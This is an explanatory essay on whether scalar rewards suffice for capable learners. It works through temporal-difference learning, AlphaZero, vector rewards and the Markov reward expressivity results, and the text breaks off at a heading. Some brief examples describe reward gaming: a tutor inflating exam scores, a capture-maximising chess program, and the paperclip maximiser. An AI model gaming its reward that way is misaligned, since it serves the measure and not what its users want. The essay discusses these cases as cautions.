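# Do More Capable Learning Systems Need Richer Reward Signals? Arguments and Evidence from Neuroscience and Machine Learning

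## Reward, loss and error signals: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a reward, which is a single number that measures how good an outcome was. Researchers disagree about whether one such number is enough for systems of any size or capability, or whether larger or more capable systems need richer training signals. The brain appears to have several such signals.

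A training signal is anything that adjusts a learner, such as a reward, a label with the right answer, a correction from a person, or an error the system computes itself. These kinds of signal are easy to confuse. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a look back over forty years in the field, Barto (2019) describes early researchers who set out to build machines that learned by trial and error but instead built machines that corrected errors.

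### Agent, reward, value and loss

The usual scheme comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and one step later the environment returns a new state and a reward. States and actions can be long lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles or the voltages for its motors, but the reward in this scheme is always one number.

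The reward function is the rule that computes the reward from what happens. Sutton and Barto place it outside the agent, even when it is computed inside the same body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also say it should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them even if it loses the game.

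The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The choice of γ can change what the agent learns. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 0 at all other times. Without discounting (γ = 1), an escape in ten steps and an escape in ten thousand have the same return, so the agent can maximize its return without escaping quickly.

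An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. Its value function estimates the return it can expect from each state if it follows that policy. A hungry animal at the entrance to a passage that leads to food has received no reward yet, but its state has a high value. The environment supplies rewards directly, whereas the agent has to learn values from experience.

A loss function measures the error that training reduces. In the simplest case, it compares the system's output with a known right answer, such as the correct label for a photograph. The right answer can also come from the data itself, which is called self-supervised learning. For example, when a language model predicts the next word of a text, the loss function can compare the prediction with the word that follows, without a reward or a human label.

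According to Barto, computing an error requires knowing what the output should have been, while computing a reward does not. A film critic can give a film two stars without knowing how to improve it. Reward can therefore be used in far more situations. For example, one can judge whether a hand reached a cup without knowing which neurons moved the arm. But learning from reward is slower, because the learner has only a single evaluation and must experiment to find out which change would have raised it.

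### How one late reward becomes several errors

Consider a mouse that walks from a gate to a corridor, from the corridor to a door, and from the door to food. The rewards on the three steps are 0, 0 and 1. The mouse could wait until the end of each trip and then revise its estimates. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, revises them at every step, using this quantity:

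error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the return that the mouse expected from the place it has just left. One step later, r + γV(next) is a better estimate of the same return because it includes the reward the mouse has just received. The difference between the two estimates is the reward prediction error. After each step, the mouse moves V(now) a fraction of the way towards the better estimate. In this example, that fraction is one half, γ is 0.9, and all values start at zero. The food ends the trip, so its value stays at zero.

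| Trip | Error on leaving gate | Error on leaving corridor | Error on leaving door | Values afterwards (gate, corridor, door) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0, 0.225, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.875 |
| After many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

On the first trip, only the last step produces an error. On the second, the step from corridor to door still brings no reward, but the door now has a value of 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. By the third trip, an error also appears at the gate. Once the values are right, the errors disappear. If somebody then takes the food away, the last step produces an error of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

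So a learner with a rare reward can have a frequent error signal, but the errors contain no information about the world beyond the rewards and the mouse's earlier experience. On the second trip their discounted sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.81, which is the return from the gate minus the zero that the mouse had expected there. The errors spread this one difference over the steps of the path. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about language models that train on human feedback, where a single reward at the end of a text becomes a dense supervision signal over all the earlier steps.

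This spreading takes time. In its simplest form, the method moves information about the food back one step per trip, so on a path of a thousand steps it would reach the gate only on the thousandth trip. The mouse must also find the food by chance before the process can begin. Working out which actions were responsible for an outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

### How one loss becomes many corrections

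Credit assignment also arises inside the learner. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. The reward or loss is one number for the whole network, but every weight needs its own adjustment. The standard method, backpropagation, finds these adjustments by working backwards from the output and calculating how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.

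A single loss can produce a different correction for each weight. In a network with four weights, for example, an input of 1 feeds two middle units through weights of 5 and 2, and these units feed the output through weights of 1 and −2. The output is 5 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 1. If the right answer is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5. The rates at which the loss changes with each weight are 1 and −2 for the first pair and 5 and 2 for the second. Training moves each weight against its own rate, so three weights go down by different amounts and one goes up.

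A reinforcement learner with a neural network does much the same. At each step, it computes one reward prediction error and multiplies it, for each weight, by how strongly that weight affects the value estimate. A network with a billion weights therefore gets a billion separate corrections from one number, so a scalar reward (one number per time step or per attempt) can still change each connection differently. But the number of corrections is a poor measure of how much the learner has learned. In the small example, the error sets only the common scale of the four corrections, and the network's existing weights and its input determine the rest.

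### Four meanings of "richer"

When someone proposes a richer signal, the proposal can mean at least four things. Imagine an agent that lives in a simulated field, needs both food and water, and gets one point at nightfall if it has found both and nothing otherwise. Its designer could enrich this reward in several ways:

1. By using more separate numbers. At nightfall the agent gets a score for food and a score for water, and nobody adds them up.
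2. By giving the reward more often. The agent gets half a point at its first meal and half at its first drink.
3. By putting more information into it. There is still one number at nightfall, but it is now a grade from 0 to 10 for how well the agent fed and watered itself. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and eleven grades carry at most about three and a half.
4. By computing it with a more elaborate rule. The agent still gets one point or none at nightfall, but the rule now takes account of the heat, the distance it walked and how thirsty it was at dawn.

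A vector reward consists of separate numbers. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for vector rewards in *Scalar reward is not enough*, using hunger and thirst among their examples. They dispute the hypothesis that maximising a scalar reward suffices for all intelligence, and point out that a scalar reward is a vector reward with one entry. If a day with three units of food and no water is compared with a day with three units of water and no food, adding up the entries gives the same total for both and hides the difference between them.

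*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) formally defines the frequency of reward as reward density, the share of a task's possible transitions that give more than the base reward, which is typically zero. If a task has a thousand possible transitions and two of them give more than the base reward, the reward density is 0.002, and the reward is sparse. The paper also cautions that sparsity alone does not reliably indicate how hard a task is.

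*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) considers adding the same constant to every reward. The agent then gets feedback at every step, but this doesn't help it learn, because the constant arrives whatever it does. This assumes that every day has the same number of steps. If the agent could end the day itself, a bonus per step would teach it to prolong the day. A reward that rises as the agent gets closer to the water also arrives at every step, but it does help the agent learn.

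Arumugam and colleagues measure how much an agent's actions reveal about its returns. For a given state, they compare the distribution of returns after one particular action with the distribution over all the actions the agent might take there, then average the difference over the states and actions the agent encounters. They call a task information-sparse if the result is close to zero for every policy the agent might start with. For example, a beginner that wanders at random through a large field scores zero nearly every night, whichever way it turned at noon, so its actions reveal almost nothing about its returns. With this measure, one can define how much information rewards provide separately from how often they arrive, though the researchers leave open how to build it into working algorithms.

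A reward can be called sparse even when the agent receives it on every step. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Its "sparse" reward is −1 on every step and +100 at the target, and it is sparse only in the sense that the −1 is the same for good and bad moves. Training was slower with this reward than with one that depended on the direction and size of each move, but performance was the same towards the end. This result comes from one task with five runs for each curve, and it suggests that a less informative reward can slow training without worsening the final result.

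The timing of rewards can matter even when their total stays fixed. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) trains an agent to choose a series of experiments, and scores the series. One version gives the agent the whole score as a reward at the end. The other rewards the rise in the score after each experiment, so that scores of 2, 3 and 7 become rewards of 2, 1 and 4. The rewards add up to 7 in both versions, but the second gave significant gains in practice. The agent's objective is the same, but rewarding each experiment makes it easier to tell how much each one contributed to the score.

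People most easily confuse the other senses of a "richer" reward with the use of an elaborate rule to compute it. Designers increasingly replace a fixed formula with a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements which outputs people prefer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement-learning environments, describes such rewards as "high-dimensional representations implicitly learned from human values". The reward model may well contain millions of parameters, but it usually gives the learner only one number for each answer, so by the other three measures the reward may be no richer than a game score.

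### Capacity and capability

"More capable" also has two meanings that need to be separated. A learner's capacity is how much it can store and compute, roughly its number of adjustable connections. Its capability is what it can do after training.

Backgammon illustrates the difference between capacity and capability. The game has about 10²⁰ states in the representation Gerald Tesauro chose for his program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s, far too many for a table with one value per state. Tesauro instead used a neural network with far fewer weights than states, and trained it by temporal-difference learning on more than a million games against itself. Barto reports that it came to play near the level of the world's strongest grandmasters. The network had the same number of connections before its first game, when it could not play at all, so training increased its capability but not its capacity.

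A learner's size and its existing skill could affect its need for richer signals in opposite ways. A larger learner has more weights to adjust, which might seem to call for more information, but one that already does a task fairly well succeeds often enough for a yes-or-no reward to be informative. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a small test of this, using models that solve puzzles by generating video and receive a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. On mazes, the model's success rate rose from 66.1 per cent to 72.9 per cent after a thousand training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it began at 2.4 per cent and ended at 2.5 per cent. The remedy was a denser reward that gave partial credit for getting parts of the structure right.

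The amount of information in the signal explains part of this. A yes-or-no signal carries about 0.92 bits when it comes out "yes" 66 per cent of the time, and about 0.16 bits when it comes out "yes" 2.4 per cent of the time. But the information fell less than sixfold while progress stopped altogether, so it cannot be the full explanation. The two cases differed in how well the model could already do the task, not in the model's size.

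### Why dopamine entered the discussion

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found that dopamine neurons respond to a reward with a strong burst only when the animal does not expect it. As the animal learns, the burst moves to earlier cues, much as the errors in the mouse's table moved back towards the gate. Researchers who knew the temporal-difference method recognised the pattern at once. The method had been developed years earlier, without knowledge of how these neurons behave. The match gave both sides of the dispute a reason to appeal to the brain, because it seemed to show that evolution had also produced a reward prediction error, and it raised the question of whether the brain uses only one.

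## The view that one number is enough

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, holds that a single number is enough to express any goal. His 2004 reward hypothesis says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. The expected total is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose an agent can either take three coins for certain or accept an even chance of ten coins or nothing. If each coin earns a reward of 1, the gamble has an average reward of 5, so the agent should take it. A designer who wants a more cautious agent can lower the reward for ten coins to 5, which reduces the gamble's average to 2.5 and makes the three coins the better choice. The hypothesis therefore leaves the designer free to choose the numbers, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling,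 Martin and colleagues, sets out the conditions that goals must meet for suitable numbers to exist.

Sutton and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind later made a different claim. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". The 2004 hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, whereas the 2021 hypothesis is about what an agent must become good at to pursue even one of them. Someone could reject the first and accept the second, for example by holding that no single number captures what people want from life, but that an animal driven only by hunger would still need to be clever.

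### A simple reward in a rich environment

The main example in *Reward is enough* is a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. It needs perception to tell good nuts from bad, motor control to collect them, planning to decide where to hide them, and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence because other squirrels steal, and it does better if it can bluff about where its nuts are. The squirrel doesn't need separate rewards for remembering or bluffing, because the complexity comes from its environment, including the leaves, the weather, the winter and the other squirrels.

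Language fits the same pattern, because an agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm and one that can negotiate gets more food. Even the need to learn comes from the environment. A human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa and face polar bears or lions, locusts or war. No brain can hold in advance all the knowledge these possible lives require, so it has to learn what its own life requires. The richer the environment and the longer the life, the larger the share of its knowledge an agent must learn. On this view, a designer who wants a more capable agent should give it a richer environment and can leave the reward unchanged.

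"Reward Is Enough" suggests that the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects could start by learning to recognise pebbles and find beaches. To collect more, it might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone or found a company. This claim is much stronger than the familiar one that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding it, because here the abilities would develop even though nobody chose the reward to produce them.

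There are also arguments against giving each ability its own training signal. The loss function of a classifier trained to label crocodiles and logs treats its errors alike, but the consequences of mistaking a crocodile for a log depend on whether one is walking or swimming. A single reward reflects those consequences and also explains why the ability is worth having. Separate signals don't specify how the abilities should work together. Prediction alone doesn't determine what an agent should do, and imitation mostly limits it to what others have already done. For example, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

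The weak point in the argument is the inference that an agent will learn whatever it needs to maximise its reward. Collecting the most pebbles may well involve ships and quarries, but a beginner may just pick up the pebbles at its feet and never discover that it could collect more. The model trained on the FlowFree puzzle barely improved, even though its reward correctly specified the goal. *Reward is enough* does not guarantee how fast an agent will learn, and concedes that one can construct environments in which learning fails. It conjectures only that powerful learners in complex environments will succeed in practice.

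The paper also considers whether reward might carry too little information to learn from. It argues that an agent can use other signals to help it maximise reward. The agent can learn to predict what it will observe next, watch other agents, and use its value function to get error signals before a late reward arrives. Sutton put this more directly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025): "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." He described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component and a model of what follows from each action. The agent learns this model by acting and seeing what happens, and reward is a small but crucial part of what the model covers. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton's research programme, similarly describes agents that learn to predict and control all their input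 signals, with reward as the most important.

Sutton and his colleagues defend a scalar reward, but they do not claim that a scalar should be the only training signal. Evidence that a learner needs more information than its reward contains therefore does not, by itself, refute their view.

### How AlphaZero learned from wins and losses

The best-known evidence for this view is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules but no human games and no advice on strategy. It learned as follows:

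1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. Its weights start at random, so at first both outputs are worthless.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead by playing out many lines from the current position. It favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network considers probable, and that lead to positions with a high v. The share of visits each move receives gives a second, better-informed set of probabilities, π.
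3. The program picks moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The result, z, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training then adjusts the weights so that v comes closer to z and p comes closer to π.

The loss function combines the two aims:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

Suppose that in some position v was 0.2 and the game ended in a win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises v. Suppose also that the network gave three possible moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search changed them to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The second term is then about 1.23. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the network's probabilities matched those from the search, so training shifts probability from the first move to the second.

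The reward is as plain as a reward can be. It has three possible values, so it carries at most about 1.6 bits per game. The training signal is much richer, because the search supplies a separate target for every move in every position. Nobody outside the program provides these targets. They come from the rules and from the network itself, which has learned from earlier results. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a learner can reach a very high level when its only reward is the result of the game, but it had an exact simulator of its world to search in. It does not show that the result alone would have been enough. (Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning, but the published loss compares v with the final result and not with the estimate one move later.)

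AlphaZero learned chess from a reward of one number, the result of each game. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. Stockfish's programmers had built much of their knowledge of chess into how it evaluated positions, with separate scores for material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and many other features. Stockfish also examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

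In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They recorded the activity of its units and tested whether a simple formula could use it to detect, for instance, whether a player had a passed pawn. For many concepts, such a formula worked better on this activity than on the raw board, which indicates that the network was computing something relevant. They also tried to predict the network's value estimate from sets of human concepts at different stages of training. Material was the most important predictor early on, while king safety and mobility became important only later.

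No term in the reward referred to kings or mobility, so the value function became far more intricate than the signal it was trained to predict. McGrath and colleagues caution that their method finds correlations and cannot show that the network uses these concepts as a person would. The formulas also recovered many of the concepts incompletely. Even with these limits, the result is a small version of what *Reward is enough* predicts, because one reward in an environment with enough structure produced several distinct kinds of knowledge.

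AlphaZero shows how skilled a system can become with a scalar reward, but it is much weaker evidence about general intelligence. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Patel asked Sutton about the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that reward may carry so little information that a system can learn only one thing at a time from it. Sutton replied that nobody had tried to build one agent for all the games. A person lives in one world, he said, and chess and video games are different situations within it. But he also said that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", meaning that current methods have no reliable way to make learning in one situation improve behaviour in another. The squirrel argument needs such transfer, because a squirrel's environment never repeats itself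 exactly.

### Several objectives in one number

Some tasks have more than one objective. A kitchen robot, for example, should clean well and keep quiet. *Reward is enough* handles such cases with a weighted sum. Suppose the reward is cleanliness minus half the noise. A thorough wash with cleanliness 10 and noise 8 scores 6, and a gentle one with cleanliness 7 and noise 1 scores 6.5, so the robot washes gently. If the reward subtracts only a fifth of the noise, the thorough wash scores higher, 8.4 to 6.8. The designer chooses the weights to set how much cleanliness is worth a given amount of quiet, and the robot then needs only the total. A scalar reward can also express different attitudes to risk, as with the coins above, or different trade-offs between sooner and later outcomes.

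For this reason, the paper treats multi-objective learning as a special case. An agent that can maximise any scalar reward in any environment can also maximise this weighted sum, while a method built for one kind of problem usually does not work on others. Vamplew and colleagues argue that their method is the more general one, because an agent that can handle vector rewards can also handle scalar rewards.

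Silver, Singh and colleagues use "general" to describe the range of goals and environments, while Vamplew and colleagues use it to describe the form of the reward. The disagreement matters in practice only if the total loses something the agent needs, as Vamplew and colleagues think it does. Part of their case is mathematical, since a weighted sum cannot pick out every sensible compromise, but they also have a simpler objection. If the owner of the kitchen robot has a baby and starts to care much more about noise, a robot that has only received the total has to learn again, because it has no record of how noisy each kind of wash was.

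### Rewards from measured outcomes

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, because human data will run out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. Silver and Sutton criticise rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, such as an expert's score for a cake recipe that nobody has baked. A system trained on such scores learns to write recipes that look good to experts, and can never find a better one that the experts underrate. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward measures the result, and Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward. Exam results could provide a grounded reward for a language tutor, and carbon dioxide measurements could provide one for a system that works on global warming.

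The essay repeats that a single grounded signal might be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence if an agent pursued it effectively enough. Steven Byrnes, who argues that the brain learns from many innate signals, agrees that a simple reward would suffice for capability. But Silver and Sutton add that such an agent would not obviously do what its users want. They suggest adding a second neural network that uses data about the user and the environment to compute a scalar reward suited to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reports of satisfaction then adjust the network.

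Suppose that in one week a user's heart rate improves by 4 points and their sleep worsens by 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8. If the user complains of exhaustion and the network changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the same week would earn 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's satisfaction as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it. In a footnote, they suggest that one may also treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, and the changing combination of measurements as an internal reward that serves it.

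This reward is still one number, but a neural network computes it from several measurements, and the network changes over time. The reward could also arrive more often and carry more information than the result of a game. In 2021, Silver, Singh and colleagues could say that a reward for collecting pebbles would do, because they were asking what makes an agent intelligent. In the 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton also ask what makes an agent useful and controllable, and the content of the reward matters a great deal for that. They have kept the scalar and moved much of the richness that their critics want into the reward function.

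Sutton told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary" (winning for a chess player, perhaps nuts for a squirrel), but that it should also include a component for understanding one's environment better. Silver seems to have something similar in mind. Physics World describes a talk in which he illustrated learning from experience with a sped-up video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down again, with no one scoring its actions.

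### Tasks without an exact score

An obvious objection to the evidence from AlphaZero is that most tasks lack the exact, quick-to-compute measure of success that board games have. A computer can apply the rules of chess almost instantly to determine who has won. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion examples counting repeats, whereas a fitness assistant that gets one report a week from its user has 52 reports after a year.

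Silver and Sutton accept part of this. They write that earlier reinforcement learners never made the leap from "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" to open-ended ones. They answer that the world is full of measurable quantities, such as costs, error rates, sales and energy use. But these quantities may not accurately measure what users want. A tutoring system trained on exam scores, for example, can raise them by teaching exam technique. Silver and Sutton expect users to notice such failures and correct the reward step by step, as people do when they see others gaming a target, but they admit that this is not guaranteed to work. It also requires users to be able to tell that something has gone wrong.

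Many numbers are available to use as rewards, but some are slow to obtain. A new drug needs years of trials, however capable the system that designed it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this delay and count it as a possible safety benefit, because it would slow down AI systems that improve themselves.

Their main recent example is AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. This takes the method well beyond board games, but a proof checker is also exact and takes little compute, so AlphaProof is weak evidence against the objection. Sutton himself told Patel that mathematics differs from the physical world because finding a proof is more like planning, whereas an agent has to learn from experience how the world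 responds to it.

Sutton relies on the value function to handle rare and distant rewards. Patel gave the example of a founder who may wait ten years for a company to pay off. Sutton answered that progress raises the founder's estimate of success, and that this rise rewards the steps along the way. The mechanism is sound, but the founder first has to learn how to make that estimate. A chess program can learn this from a vast number of finished games, but a founder may see the end of only two or three companies in a lifetime, and so has to learn most of it from other people's companies, from advice and from a general understanding of how the world works.

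## The view that one number cannot state every goal

Animals need food, water, warmth, safety and company, and an animal with plenty of one can still die from lack of another. Vamplew and colleagues start from this fact in their reply to "Reward is enough". Evolution selects only for reproduction, but it has produced animals that pursue many separate objectives with several learning systems. Vamplew and colleagues think a capable machine should also have a vector reward, with one entry for each objective.

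One of their arguments is that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This inference is weak, because a return already adds up rewards that arrive at very different times. A burn can subtract 50 points now, and a missed meal can subtract 5 points tomorrow. Bodies do measure their needs separately, but the brain may still combine the measurements before it learns from them.

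For machines, their main concern is that priorities change, as when the kitchen robot's owner has a baby. An agent that gets separate scores can learn several policies in advance, one for each plausible set of priorities, and switch between them. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that this requires more computation, and that the amount grows with the number of objectives.

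The agent that Vamplew and colleagues propose still has to choose one action at a time, so it uses a utility function to turn its separate scores into a single number. Both sides therefore combine the objectives, but they disagree about who should do it and when. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer combines them before the agent starts learning. Vamplew and colleagues want the agent to combine them after it has learned about each one separately. Sutton rejected this distinction when he heard them speak in 2015, telling them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

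Vamplew and colleagues also consider scalar rewards unsafe. The agent that founds a company to collect more pebbles reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a highly intelligent machine uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. They would add objectives for safety and ethics, and let an overseer review the agent's behaviour and change the balance between objectives. An agent with a separate score for each objective could also explain its choices, for example by reporting that it turned left because this halved the chance of hitting someone, although it took a few seconds longer.

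But the pebble collector is dangerous because its reward leaves out nearly everything people care about. A vector reward for pebbles and paperclips would be no safer, while a scalar reward that subtracted enough for every injury would be safer than either. The better argument for vectors is that, in practice, designers forget things and choose bad weights, and they can find and fix these mistakes more easily if the scores are separate. In their own research on harmful side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely was much harder and slower on some problems.

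### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

Suppose that an agent can spend its day in one of three ways. The first policy yields 10 units of food and no water, the second yields 4 of each, and the third yields 10 units of water and no food. Its reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of w on food and 1 − w on water. The scores are then:

- food only: 10w
- balanced: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- water only: 10(1 − w)

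If w is at least 0.5, the food-only policy scores at least 5. If w is smaller, the water-only policy scores more than 5. The balanced policy always scores 4, so no weighted sum selects it, although it is the only policy that meets both needs. (Negative weights could select it, but only by treating food and water as harmful.)

A defender of scalar reward can reply that the agent should alternate. If it collects food one day and water the next, it averages 5 units of each per day, which is better than 4 of each. For an agent that can store what it collects, the balanced policy is therefore a poor one, and it is correctly never ranked first under a weighted sum. More generally, if an agent can mix its policies freely and only the averages matter, any mix that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another is among the best under some weighted sum.

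However, alternating between food and water may only tie for the best score. With equal weights, it averages 5 per day, but so does collecting food every day and never water. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer alternating to a plan that would make it die of thirst.

A different scalar reward solves this problem. At nightfall, the agent receives a reward equal to the smaller of its two totals, which is 0 for either extreme policy and 4 for the balanced one. The agent's state must include the running totals, because whether it should look for food or water in the afternoon depends on what it found in the morning. Vamplew and colleagues describe a similar reward for a goal with a threshold. They object that giving one reward at the end makes learning slow, and that an agent that has the separate totals might as well learn from them directly.

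The designer can avoid the delay by rewarding each rise in the smaller total as it happens. An agent with 3 units of food and 2 of water would receive a reward of 1 for the next unit of water and 0 for the next unit of food. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the same amount as before. The other objection may well be right, but it concerns how efficiently the agent learns, so one number is still enough to state the goal.

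A limit remains for goals that concern averages. Suppose that the agent can store nothing and tosses a coin each morning to choose between food only and water only. Each day it ends up with none of one or the other, but on average it gets 5 of each. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish between scoring each outcome and averaging the scores, and averaging the outcomes first and then scoring the averages. The two methods rank the policies differently:

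| Policy | Average food and water | Average of each day's smaller total | Smaller of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Water only | 0, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 5, 5 | 0 | 5 |

No scalar reward for the day's outcome can produce the ranking in the last column, even if it takes the whole day into account. The expected return of the coin toss is the average of the returns from food only and water only, so it cannot be higher than both.

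An animal that needs water every day should ignore the last column anyway. The column would matter to someone who owned a thousand such agents and pooled what they collected, but that person could base the reward on the pooled totals. The hard cases are goals that concern the chances themselves. For example, a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients may prefer tossing a coin over choosing either patient outright. A reward that depends only on who gets the dose cannot express this preference.

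### Tasks that need memory

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on what happened earlier. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep walking in the same direction, whichever it is, when the agent's state contains only its position.

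Their simplest interesting example amounts to an agent that alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and should press a different colour in each room. Suppose the designer sets the rewards at 3 for red and 1 for green in the left room, and 2 for red and 5 for green in the right room. The two acceptable policies then earn 3 + 5 = 8 and 1 + 2 = 3 per round, for a total of 11. The two unacceptable policies earn 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 5 = 6, also for a total of 11. The totals are equal whatever rewards the designer chooses, because each pair of policies uses each of the four rewards once. So the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both of the unacceptable ones.

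Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some tasks that no Markov reward could express. The share of tasks that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also developed an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establishes that none exists.

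Adding a little memory solves the two-room problem while keeping the reward a single number. If the state includes the last button the agent pressed, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every change of colour.

Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a vector reward can also solve this problem. Each press of the green button earns +1 on one scale and −1 on another, and pressing red earns nothing on either. With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that never presses green gets a return of 0 on the first scale, one that presses it in only one room gets about 5, and one that presses it in both gets 10. Miura counts a policy as acceptable if its return is at least 2 on the first scale and at least −8 on the second, so only the policies that press green in exactly one room are acceptable.

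The second scale is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. The solution works because it sets both a lower and an upper limit on how much the agent presses green. Miura's result is therefore better evidence for using limits than for measuring more things.

Miura also proved that enough scales and limits can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones, if each policy always takes the same action in the same state and no acceptable policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as an unacceptable one. This can fail for policies that choose at random. An agent that presses buttons at random in both rooms has a return of 5 on the green scale and passes, although it often presses the same colour twice. No other scales and lower limits would exclude it while accepting both acceptable policies, because on average it behaves like an even mixture of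 the two.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues approached the question from the other side and asked what someone's preferences must be like for a scalar Markov reward to express them. They proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions, or axioms:

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to judge them equally good. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare does not meet this condition.
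2. Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate also prefers apples to chocolate.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
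5. Temporal indifference: if the same extra step comes before two possible futures, it multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on the step, but the step can't reverse the preference.

The first four conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If preferences meet them, one can give every complete history a score so that the best prospect has the highest average score. The reward for each step can then be the change it makes to the score, like the payments for each rise in the smaller total. The fifth condition allows the reward to be computed from the latest step alone.

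This separates the problems that memory can solve from those it cannot. The two-room task violates temporal indifference, because pressing either the red or the green button in one room makes the other button the better choice in the next. Adding the last button pressed to the state solves this. The doctor's coin toss violates independence, which requires that if giving the dose to either patient is equally good, a toss between them is just as good and no better. This requirement holds however much the doctor remembers.

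### Stricter tests

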